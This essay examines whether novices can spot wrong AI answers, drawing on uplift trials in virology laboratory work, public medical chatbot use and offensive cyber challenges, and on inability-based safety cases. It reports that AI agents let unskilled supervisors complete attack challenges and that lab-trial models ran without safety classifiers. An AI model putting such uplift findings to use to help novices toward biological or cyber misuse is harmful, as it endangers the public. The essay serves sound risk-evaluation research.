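The scores of people with AI rose on most task sets as they kept working. This is weak evidence against the idea that people mainly talked themselves out of right answers, which should have made scores fall. However, people recorded answers only every half hour, so a correct answer that someone rejected in the first ten minutes would not have been recorded.

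The scoring may also make the problem look bigger than it was. On the first three tests in the table, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if the person selects all the correct ones and no others. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 85% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets 44% of such questions right. At 75%, the score drops to 24%. A novice who wrongly changed one statement in ten could therefore lose nearly half of the model's score.

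The study cannot separate these explanations because the researchers did not assign anyone a checking procedure. If they had told one group to copy a particular model's answer, another to take a vote among three models, and a third to work freely, the differences between the groups would have shown how much people's own choices helped or hurt them. Self-reported checking rates cannot replace this comparison, since people probably check most when a question is hard.

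Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, seems to be an exception. Novices with AI scored 27.8%, above both the models' average of 10.7% and the best model's 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this to suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. But the evidence is weak, because the study used only 18 of these questions, with one participant on each. A score of 27.8% is therefore five right answers, and the best model's score would be about four. Some participants also found the exact questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on this set early.

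The study has other limits. All the multiple-choice data come from ten people, who earned an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers. They therefore had less reason to check carefully than someone with a goal of their own. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the study, although only 11% of participants used it and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, objects that accuracy remained low even with AI and that the study did not track how people combined the different models. The tasks also required only written answers and code, whereas novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) had to carry out the work in a laboratory.

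### Members of the public with medical questions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, came closer to measuring how well people filter unreliable AI answers. They randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person read up to two of ten short scenarios, such as one about a sudden severe headache. They had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

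Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. When the researchers gave the models the whole scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the best action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better at choosing an action than people without a chatbot, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

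The chat records show that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of their conversations with people, partly because people left out important details. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person supplied more later.

The second loss came when people decided which suggestions to keep. They must have dropped a relevant one in at least a third of conversations, since the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations and fewer than 35% of people listed one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. If everything they listed came from the models, they accepted about 69% of the correct suggestions and 56% of the wrong ones. The ratio of *t* to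 *f* is then 1.2, close to the ratio for people who saw only a model's answers to exam problems in the experiment by Palod and colleagues.

In the medical trial, people filtered the chatbot's suggestions poorly because they rejected too many correct ones (under-reliance) and accepted too many wrong ones (over-reliance). Simply telling them to trust the chatbot more, or less, would have fixed only one of these problems.

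Some people thought of useful checks. One seems to have held back a symptom to test the model's suggestions against it later, and others steered the conversation away from the model's mistakes. At least two relied on much weaker clues, including one who explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Repeating the question could have caught one of the most dangerous errors. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

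All three models date from 2024, and each participant used only one, so none could compare models. The scenarios were hypothetical, and people with real symptoms might have taken more care. Newer models would probably do better alone, but Bean and colleagues doubt that this would automatically help users. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. It named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and its results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. Researchers therefore cannot safely use a simulated novice to estimate how well real novices filter answers.

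AI helped in the biology study but not in the medical trial. One likely reason is that people without AI had a much better alternative in the medical trial. Reliable public websites explain common illnesses in plain language, while novices without AI scored close to zero on the virology test. The biology questions also came as complete texts that people could paste into a chatbot, and about 80% of those with AI asked a model directly for an answer at some point. A patient needs some medical knowledge to decide which facts to mention, and checking the reply afterwards does not make up for leaving out an important symptom.

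### Computer tasks that reveal their own errors

On computer tasks, a novice can sometimes run an AI's answer to see whether it works. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested 157 people on computer-security challenges for the AI Security Institute. They gave a randomly chosen half AI chatbots, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

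Most of the differences in completion rates could have been due to chance. On the easiest of three linked series of challenges, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. The AI refused requests from half of the people who had it, which slowed some of them down. AI helped novices most on the first questions of a series. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave novices some basic skills and the motivation to carry on.

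The same researchers later tried the challenges with AI agents, which run commands and see the results themselves (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). Agents available in April 2026 solved each challenge in under an hour. The person supervising them needed no real knowledge of computer security and mainly stepped in when a program got stuck.

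The models were both newer and more independent, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes. But an agent that can test its own attempts can discard the failures without asking the user to judge them. On tasks like these, a novice's poor judgement is not a safeguard, and an inability claim based on people using 2025 chatbots would have been out of date within months.

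## A laboratory trial and what its transcripts showed

Laboratory work gives slower and less clear feedback than a computer task. An attempt may take days, and when it fails, a novice may not know whether the AI's advice was wrong or their technique was poor. In the largest laboratory trial of novices, few people succeeded with or without AI, and researchers have since studied the records to find out why.

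### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, the participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, on tasks that together modelled a workflow from virus research. The researchers used low-risk materials and presented the tasks as separate exercises. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

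Participants had a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They could try each task as often as they liked, and the staff who measured the results did not know which group a sample came from. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including several at once. The models ran without safety classifiers, the programs that normally block dangerous requests.

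The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks.

| Task | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 78% | 82% |
| Core task 1 | 55% | 69% |
| Core task 2 | 18% | 16% |
| Core task 3 | 12% | 18% |
| Extra task | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row represents five people without AI and four with it, so one more success in the AI group would have erased the difference. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. The lack of a significant difference is therefore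 weak evidence that AI had no effect.

The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model's assumptions, the true ratio has a 95% chance of lying in that range, so the effect of AI might be anything from cutting the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. The estimated probability that AI helped at all is about 86%. The researchers had not planned this analysis before seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than a preplanned one.

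Other results also suggested a modest benefit. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at every step except the last one of core task 2. The clearest gain was on core task 1, which the AI group completed about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at core task 1, against 63% of those without. That comparison leaves out everyone who dropped out, so it is less reliable than one that includes all participants.

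### Explanations for the small effect

Before the trial, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on written questions about problems in their own specialties, according to one of the trial's co-authors, who was writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The models' test performance evidently did not fully carry over to the novices' results.

One explanation in the trial's paper is that novices "may lack the foundational knowledge to recognize incorrect or incomplete responses". Experts write the test questions in technical language, and when experts use a model, they can judge its answers and ask precise follow-up questions. The paper presents this explanation as a hypothesis, which the trial could not test because no experts did the same tasks with the same models.

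As some supporting evidence, the researchers note that between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it came to think it would have helped them more. The AI users may have learned from failed experiments to distrust the models, much as people in the experiment by Jones and colleagues stopped following a bad adviser once they saw the correct answers. But people can grow warier of a model in general without noticing which of its answers are wrong.

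Another explanation is that people did not use the models as well as they could have. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the trial, and the AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day. Yet 40% of that group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. METR points out that a trial like this measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, and that many users may be slow to learn.

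If that were the main obstacle, one might expect heavier users to do better. The researchers measured use in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. People who used more tokens per session were not reliably more likely to succeed at core task 1. The estimated odds ratio was 1.39 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73), so the data are compatible with a large benefit from heavier use or with some harm. The analysis covered only core task 1 because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. Struggling participants may also have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit.

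### Hands-on skill as a rival explanation

Perhaps the advice was good enough, and people failed because they could not carry it out. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The researchers suggest that a demonstration may convey some laboratory skills better than text.

Earlier public trials of hands-on laboratory work were rare, and they were small, short or both. In a 2025 pilot, employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, attempted a laboratory task with either an AI reasoning model or only the internet. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. The pilot's organisers had less evidence but reached a similar view, that in many cases the main barrier for untrained people was skill rather than knowledge.

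Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity specialists risk relying too heavily on this barrier. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience among SecureBio's scientists. In their view, the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

The trial gives them some support. The researchers had expected core task 1 to be hard because it depends on careful technique that people usually learn from a mentor. But more than half of the internet group managed it, and AI seemed to help most with this task. AI made no visible difference to final success at core task 2, which began with a choice that people could make entirely at a computer. If manual skill were the only obstacle, one would expect AI to help more with the computer work than with the careful handling. The tasks differed in other ways too, so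 this pattern is only suggestive, but it gave researchers a reason to look closely at that choice.

### A choice that needed no laboratory skill

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a US policy research organisation, published a reanalysis of the AI group's records. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reconstructs what participants did at this point in core task 2 from their chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They had to pick the right components from a supplied set and choose a suitable method for combining them. The information they had been given contained everything they needed to make the choice.

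Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials for the task. The first analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct, but only 12 people succeeded. On those figures, nearly everyone who requested materials seemed to have the right plan, and most seemed to have failed at the manual work.

However, many people had requested several components, only some of which were right. Requesting the right component among others didn't mean a person had chosen correctly, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see which components each person had used in their last attempt.

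| Stage of core task 2, AI group | First analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right components | 56 | 33 |
| Also used the right method | – | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success among people counted as having the right plan | 21% | 41% |

The reanalysis attributes most of the failures to flawed plans. In both analyses, 48 people requested materials and did not succeed. The first analysis attributed four of those failures to the choice of components and left the other 44 to be explained by later steps. In the reanalysis, 31 of the 48 made their last attempt with the wrong components or the wrong method, so it would have failed even with perfect technique. The other 17 had a plan that could have worked.

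The transcripts also suggest that many of the wrong plans came from the models, which frequently gave incorrect advice. The trial's paper had already noted that models often made mistakes at this stage. People with AI sent their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. Many of those with AI used its answer in the laboratory, whatever doubts they had about it.

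The 31 failures may not all have come from bad advice that nobody noticed. Some people may have ignored good advice, misread it or left out information the model needed. A few may have suspected that the plan was wrong but tried it because they had no better one. The figures also cover only the AI group, so they do not show how many people without AI made the same wrong choice. The internet group succeeded at core task 2 only slightly more often, at 18% against 16%, so it is unclear whether the models' mistakes left people worse off than searching the web would have.

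### How hard was the manual work?

Of the 29 people with the right plan, 12 (41%) succeeded at the manual step. Rodriguez and colleagues write only that the success rate for novices with such a plan "could be as high as 41%". The other 31 people had an unworkable plan, so they were never fairly tested on their technique. The rate among all 60 would be 20% if those 31 would have failed even with the right plan, and 41% if they would have done as well as the others.

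The figure may be below 41%, because the people who chose well may also have been better at the manual work. Participants who succeeded at one core task tended to succeed at others. They had to complete core task 1 before they could attempt core task 3, so finishing all three meant succeeding at tasks 2 and 3. If those two successes had been unrelated, about 2% of the internet group and 3% of the AI group would have finished all three. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that some participants were more able or more persistent.

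Classifying people by their last attempt also adds uncertainty. Suppose someone starts with the right components, fails because of poor technique, wrongly blames the plan and switches to other components. The reanalysis would count that person as having chosen badly, which would make the manual work look easier than it was. Even without these problems, with only 29 people, a 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 26% to 59%.

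The reanalysis is therefore consistent with both explanations. If all 60 people had used the right plan and succeeded 41% of the time, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. Better advice, or better checking of it, could have roughly doubled the number of people who completed the task, but more than half would still have failed.

### Newer models and badly worded questions

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the trial's models with models from 2026. They found that the older models made several consequential mistakes that the newer ones no longer make, and that they handled poorly worded questions much less well.

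The second finding matters because novices often don't know what information a model needs. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, for example, people left out important symptoms. A model that handles vague questions well leaves novices with fewer errors to catch.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future trials with more advanced models could find greater uplift. That seems likely for the planning stage of a task like core task 2. More advanced models would also weaken the first premise of the inability argument, that the model is often wrong. But better advice at a computer does not guarantee success in a laboratory, and measuring the effect on novices would take another trial.

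Such trials are hard to run quickly enough to keep up with new models. Four new frontier models came out while this one was running. According to METR's account, the trial cost $1.9 million and needed four people's full attention for more than a year. The account proposes running in-depth trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each new model.

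### Did participants compare the models?

Participants could cross-check answers by putting the same question to models from three companies, and their training had included exercises on reducing made-up answers. Across the AI group, OpenAI's models accounted for 42% of the tokens, Google's for 33% and Anthropic's for 26%.

These totals do not show whether anyone compared answers. Participants may have used different models at different times, or each may have used only one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* does not report how often people put the same question to two models, repeated a question or asked one model to criticise another. Heavy use is poor evidence of checking, since someone can send a hundred messages to one model without checking any of its answers. The trial therefore measured what novices achieved when they were free to check answers,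 but not how well checking works.

The choice in core task 2 would be a good place to look for an answer, because it had a correct solution that people could work out from the information supplied. Researchers could go through the saved conversations and count three things:

- how many people asked more than one model about the choice
- how often the models disagreed
- whether people who saw a disagreement were more likely to end up with the right plan

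If the models usually disagreed when one was wrong, comparing their answers could have warned many of the 31 people before they started work, but if the models made the same mistake, the comparison would have reassured them instead. Running a program might have been a better check in that case, as it was for some of the maths problems Ma and Zhang tested. Doing this analysis by hand would be slow, and METR lists finding the bad advice in hundreds of pages of conversation as an unsolved problem in running these trials.

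### Results as a filter

A novice who cannot judge a plan can still try it and see what happens. If a chatbot gives someone a bread recipe and the loaf comes out well, the recipe was almost certainly sound, and the baker needed no knowledge of yeast to find that out. Judging a recipe by its loaf is a filter with a very low *f*, because a bad recipe seldom produces a good loaf.

The filter's weakness is in *t*, the rate at which it accepts right answers. A sound recipe passes only if the baker carries it out properly. If a beginner does that 40% of the time, *t* is 0.4 for one attempt, and most sound recipes fail the first test. Several attempts raise *t*, but each takes an afternoon and another bag of flour.

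A failed loaf is also hard to interpret. Let *a* be the chance that the recipe is right before anyone tries it, and *h* the chance that the baker carries out a right recipe successfully. If a wrong recipe never works and the attempts are independent, then after *n* failures

chance that the recipe is wrong = (1 − *a*) / ((1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)ⁿ)

The table starts from a recipe that is as likely to be right as wrong.

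| Failed attempts with the same recipe | Chance the recipe is wrong: beginner (*h* = 0.4) | Chance the recipe is wrong: skilled baker (*h* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 91% |
| 2 | 74% | 99% |
| 3 | 82% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 93% | More than 99.9% |

The skilled baker learns more from one failure than the beginner does from three. Poor technique spoils good plans and also makes bad ones harder to recognise, so manual skill and undetected bad advice are not entirely separate explanations for the trial's results. A participant who kept failing had reason to suspect both the plan and their own technique. A beginner may also repeat the same slip every time, and would then learn even less from further failures than the table suggests.

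The trial gave participants several advantages in using results this way. They had clear targets, and staff measured whether they met them. For core task 2, participants could send samples for analysis every day and get results within 24 hours. Even so, 31 of the 60 people who requested materials were still using an unworkable plan in their last attempt.

Time was probably part of the problem, because a person who has time for only a few attempts cannot rule out many bad plans. In the warm-up, where people could try again quickly, about 80% of each group succeeded, and those who did typically needed eight attempts without AI and five with it. On the two harder core tasks, people who succeeded typically did so by their second attempt, though these tasks differed from the warm-up in more than how quickly people could retry.

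Outside the trial, each attempt would usually take more money and effort, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to set up equipment or join the separate tasks into one continuous project. But someone working alone would not have to stop after eight weeks. METR acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether trials like this one underestimate or overestimate what happens in the real world.

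Testing each part separately makes results more informative. A baker who first checks that the yeast foams in warm water has ruled out one cause of a flat loaf before using any flour. But a novice may also need to ask the chatbot which parts can be tested and what a good result looks like.

Some plans should not be tested this way. For example, a medication schedule might appear to work for months while slowly damaging the mother's health.

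## Combining the checks and testing an inability claim against them

A novice can put an answer through several checks and keep it only if it passes them all. The son with the medication schedule could ask two models, then check whatever they agree on against the leaflets. The second check is worth the trouble only if it catches errors the first missed.

### Two filters in a row

In the earlier quiz example, a filter that accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones leaves 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones, raising precision from 0.40 to 0.64. A second filter with the same rates and independent errors accepts about 26 of those right answers and 5 of the wrong ones, which raises precision to 0.83 but lowers coverage to 0.31.

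The arithmetic is easier with the odds of right answers to wrong ones, which each independent filter multiplies by its ratio of *t* to *f*:

odds after two filters = *a* / (1 − *a*) × *t₁* / *f₁* × *t₂* / *f₂*

Here the odds start at 0.67 and each filter multiplies them by 2.67, so they rise to 1.8 and then to 4.7. If the second filter made the same decisions as the first, the odds would stay at 1.8. In most real pairs, the second filter multiplies the odds by something between 1 and 2.67.

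| Second filter | Right answers left | Wrong answers left | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the first | 32 | 18 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Partly overlaps with the first | 29 | 11 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Independent of the first | 26 | 5 | 0.31 | 0.83 |

In the middle row, the second filter accepts 90% of the right answers that passed the first filter and 60% of the wrong ones that did. Across all 100 answers, it still accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, so it would seem as useful as the independent filter if tested alone. To measure what a second check adds, researchers have to test it on answers that have already passed the first.

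Checks that draw on the same information tend to miss the same errors. Repeating a question and comparing models both miss a misconception that the models share, so it is better to combine a vote with looking the claim up than with another vote. The order of the checks doesn't change which answers survive, but voting first leaves 50 answers to look up instead of 100.

### From single answers to a whole project

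Most projects need more than one right answer. If a project has five independent steps that must all be right, a novice succeeds about 1% of the time with no filter (0.4⁵), 11% with one filter (0.64⁵) and 38% with two independent filters (0.826⁵).

These figures assume that the novice ends up with an accepted answer for every step. The chance that the first answers to all five steps pass both filters is only 0.31⁵, or 0.3%. A novice who asks again after each rejection will need about 3.2 answers per step on average, or 16 for the whole project, which is not much work with a chatbot.

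Asking again helps only if the model sometimes gets the step right. Suppose the 40% average combines two equally common kinds of step, and the model is right 80% of the time on one kind and never right on the other. The project can then succeed only if all five steps are of the first kind, which has a 1 in 32 chance. Two filters raise the success rate from 1% to only 2.6%, compared with 38% if the model had a 40% chance on every step.

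Both filters together accept 53% of answers on the steps the model can do and 9% on the steps it can't, so the novice would at least get a warning from repeated rejections. After eight in a row, a sensible person would stop asking and look for help elsewhere.

Immediately obvious errors help the novice. If three of the five steps fail as obviously as a program that crashes, and the novice can retry them until they work, only the other two steps need filtering. The success rates become 16% without a filter, 41% with one filter and 68% with two filters.

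Steps may also succeed or fail together. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* multiplies the success rates for the three core tasks in its trial to explain why few novices completed all three. But there were some signs in the trial's results that some novices are better than others at every step. If so, multiplying the averages will understate how many complete a project.

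### The case that the gap still protects

One argument that novices' poor judgement still limits misuse is that real projects are long. The table shows the same calculation, with the same two filters, for other models and longer tasks.

| Model's accuracy at each step | Steps | No filter | One filter | Two independent filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 1% | 11% | 38% |
| 40% | 20 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 2% |
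| 80% | 5 | 33% | 64% | 84% |
| 80% | 20 | 1% | 17% | 50% |
| 95% | 5 | 77% | 91% | 96% |
| 95% | 20 | 36% | 68% | 86% |

With a model that is right 40% of the time, a 20-step project is very unlikely to succeed, even with two filters. Shared errors lower the odds further, because the filters then miss some of the same wrong answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI agents may fail together if they use the same underlying model or the same tools, though it found little evidence of this in deployed systems. The tests by Kim and colleagues are more direct evidence, since models from different companies often chose the same wrong answer.

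On some kinds of judgement, current models are still wrong often enough for this to matter. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) built 20 tasks from real records of drug discovery and genomics research. An AI agent saw only the records that existed when the laboratory had to decide what to do next, and had to commit to a decision itself. Its answer was then scored on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The best two agents, which used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria.

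The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When Reilly and colleagues added a one-sentence hint, they found that the agents had the necessary knowledge. This is probably the best recent evidence for the protective view, because an expert can often supply such a hint and a novice usually can't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* similarly suggests that novices may not know what follow-up questions to ask. A filter that only accepts or rejects finished answers doesn't help novices find the right hint or question.

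The benchmark is limited evidence, though. Another choice might have been as good as the laboratory's, and each agent attempted each task only once. The benchmark also does not show whether different agents made the same bad choices. If they chose differently, a novice who compared them would at least know that something was uncertain.

### The case that the gap is closing

The same table supports the opposite view. Without any checking, a model that is right 95% of the time completes a 20-step project 36% of the time, far more often than a model that is right 40% of the time does with two filters. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, many novices would have done better by copying a strong model's answers. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled people in the laboratory trial.

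Better models may be harder to filter, because they repeat or share more of their remaining errors. How much this matters depends on how accurate the model is in the first place. The poor filter in the table has the same rates as keeping only Claude Opus 4.7's consistent answers in Ding's tests:

| Model's accuracy | Filter | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Good (accepts 80% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones) | 86% |
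| 95% | Poor (accepts 96% of right answers, 75% of wrong ones) | 96% |
| 40% | Poor (accepts 96% of right answers, 75% of wrong ones) | 46% |

The accurate model with the poor filter beats the weaker model with the good filter, and would do so even without a filter. But where accuracy is still around 40%, as it may be for choosing experiments, a filter this poor is nearly useless. So both sides of this argument may be right, but about different tasks.

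The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some support to each. It finds that AI systems have generally become more reliable but still commonly make mistakes on complex tasks. It also notes that several major developers added extra safeguards in 2025, though they did so out of uncertainty, not because they had found that novices could use the models successfully.

### The case that skill and access matter more

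Some experts think that novices fail mainly because of practical obstacles, such as acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures, so how well they judge AI answers hardly matters. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Researchers are presumably much better than novices at judging the answers, so this suggests a limit that better filtering would not remove.

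Jia and colleagues reply that critics lump together skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, that following a procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and that diagnosing a failure no document covers takes years. Diagnosis depends more on judgement than on dexterity, and it is close to the skill a novice needs to tell a bad plan from bad technique. If these estimates are right, the slowest part of the "physical" barrier to overcome is partly a discernment gap.

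Brent and McKelvey go further and argue that models can already guide motivated users. They want tests that follow the structure of the whole task and cover each element that success depends on. Such tests would help show which barrier stops people.

Better filtering also improves a novice's chance of success when physical obstacles remain. Suppose a novice has only a 10% chance of carrying out a sound five-step plan. Moving from one filter to two then raises the chance of overall success from 1.1% to 3.8%, which is about three and a half times as high, the same ratio as for someone with no physical obstacle. The low absolute chance might reassure some developers, but it would not reassure one who measures uplift as a ratio, as Anthropic did in its planning trial.

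### What biological evaluations measure

In principle, developers' own tests could help settle the disagreement. In June 2025 Epoch AI examined the published biological evaluations of eight AI companies. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had quickly matched or passed human experts' scores on most of the public sets, including some meant to capture practical laboratory skills.

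According to Epoch AI, a poor score on such a test is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a good score is "highly ambiguous" because the tests leave out so much of the real world. They also test the model alone, so they can help show whether it is often wrong, but not whether a novice would notice. Developers had little need to make assumptions about users while scores were low, but now that scores are high, an inability argument has to depend on what users can't do, which these tests don't measure.

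Epoch AI found that most of the other evaluations were described in too little detail to interpret. Anthropic's planning trial with Claude Opus 4 involved people, but the company did not publish the marking scheme or explain where its thresholds came from. Like an earlier trial of Meta's Llama 3, the trial was a written exercise that did not test hands-on skill. As far as Epoch AI knew, four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no results.

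Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stricter protections, because the risk was plausible and the evidence could not rule it out. It called for physical trials but expected them to leave some doubt. A trial might overestimate uplift if the task is too simple or the laboratory is fully equipped, and underestimate it if participants have too little time or motivation. Active Site's later trial was open to biases in both directions.

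### How confident an inability claim can be

Evidence about novices is only one part of an inability claim, and doubts about the parts compound. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small fragment of the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues. All seven components of the fragment had to hold, just as a novice has to get every step of a long project right. Being 95% confident in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would fall to 48%.

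Suppose a developer is 99.3% sure of each of six components but only 70% sure that novices cannot spot the model's errors. Overall confidence is then 67%. Further work on the six strong components could raise it to 70% at most.

The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the conclusion needs all of them. Barrett and colleagues point out that several different arguments for the same claim might justify more confidence. For example, a developer might argue that novices will fail because they can't recognise bad advice, and separately because they lack practical skill. If each reason has an 80% chance of being sufficient and the two are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one is sufficient.

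However, the two reasons may not be independent. A newer model that gives better advice may also be better at diagnosing poor technique from a photograph, which would weaken both reasons at once. In the extreme case, the two always fail together, so the second reason adds nothing and confidence stays at 80%.

Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much safety work each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers decide for themselves when they have done enough. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins (2026) also wants AI safety cases to borrow more from the methods of established safety-critical industries.

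Anthropic once used unreliability to help define its safety levels. Barrett and colleagues quote its description of level-two systems, which showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but gave information that was "not yet useful due to insufficient reliability" or was no better than a search engine could provide. Whether such a claim is true depends on how reliable the answers are after a user has checked them.

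### A direct test of the premise

To test whether novices can discern good answers, researchers could give the same set of answers to five groups:

| Group | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Experts, working unaided | How well training allows people to judge these answers |
| Novices, reading only | The size of the gap before any check |
| Novices, free to check as they like | What people do without instructions |
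| Novices, assigned a procedure | What the checks achieve when people use them |
| A program that applies the procedure | Whether human judgement adds anything or gets in the way |

The procedure could be to ask three models in separate conversations, look up any points where their answers differ, and reject whatever remains unsettled. Participants would need several current models, a bonus for correct verdicts, and hours or days to work, because someone with a serious goal would not stop after three minutes.

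Researchers should report precision and coverage for every group, along with *t* and *f*. Suppose experts accept 85% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones. If novices who follow the procedure accept 60% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones, they are barely filtering, which would support the premise for that kind of task. If they accept 80% and 30%, that would cast doubt on the premise, even if they can't explain what is wrong with any answer they reject.

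The program matters because a novice could follow its output. If the novices do badly and the program does well, the premise holds only until somebody shares the program, and a chatbot could probably write it. A developer should therefore judge the claim by whichever does better, the novices or the program.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues against designing uplift studies around statistical power, favouring detailed descriptions of how AI changes what people do. That makes sense for laboratory work, where each person produces only a handful of results in weeks, but judging answers is much quicker. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of answers people sort correctly, a trial needs about 350 independent judgements per group. Judgements by the same person are correlated, so if each person judges 40 answers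 and the correlation is a modest 0.05, the trial needs about 26 people per group. It would cost a tiny fraction of what Active Site's trial did, and researchers could still interview participants about how they reached their verdicts.

A checking procedure might also make novices perform worse, for instance by making them more confident in errors that the models share, so the analysis should count the cases where it hurts as well as those where it helps. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

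Harmless stand-in tasks are enough for all of this. Researchers already use them in uplift studies, partly because realistic trials could break national security laws or weapons treaties. To test discernment, models need to fail at the stand-ins in similar ways to the dangerous task, but the subject can be different. Without involving novices, authorised evaluators could measure how often models are wrong on the sensitive questions and how often they share an error. They could then choose harmless questions, such as how to adapt a recipe for several allergies at once, for which both rates are similar. Some tasks should have linked steps, so that researchers can check whether multiplying the steps' success rates correctly predicts the success rate for a whole project.

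Testers should set the threshold for passing before they see the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends pairing uplift studies with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. The threshold also needs a margin to allow for later models and better ways of using them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of treating any one-time test of a model's capabilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

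Suppose the threshold is a 50% chance of completing a five-step project. With a model that is right 40% of the time and two independent filters, novices have a 38% chance, so the inability claim holds. If the next model is right 60% of the time, the same filters raise their chance to 64%, and the claim fails even though the novices haven't changed. The margin below the threshold matters even for a model that never changes, because anyone can download an open-weight model, such as the one in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), keep it, and later check its answers with a stronger model.

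Any safeguard that relies on users not noticing wrong answers shares this premise, and would need the same test.
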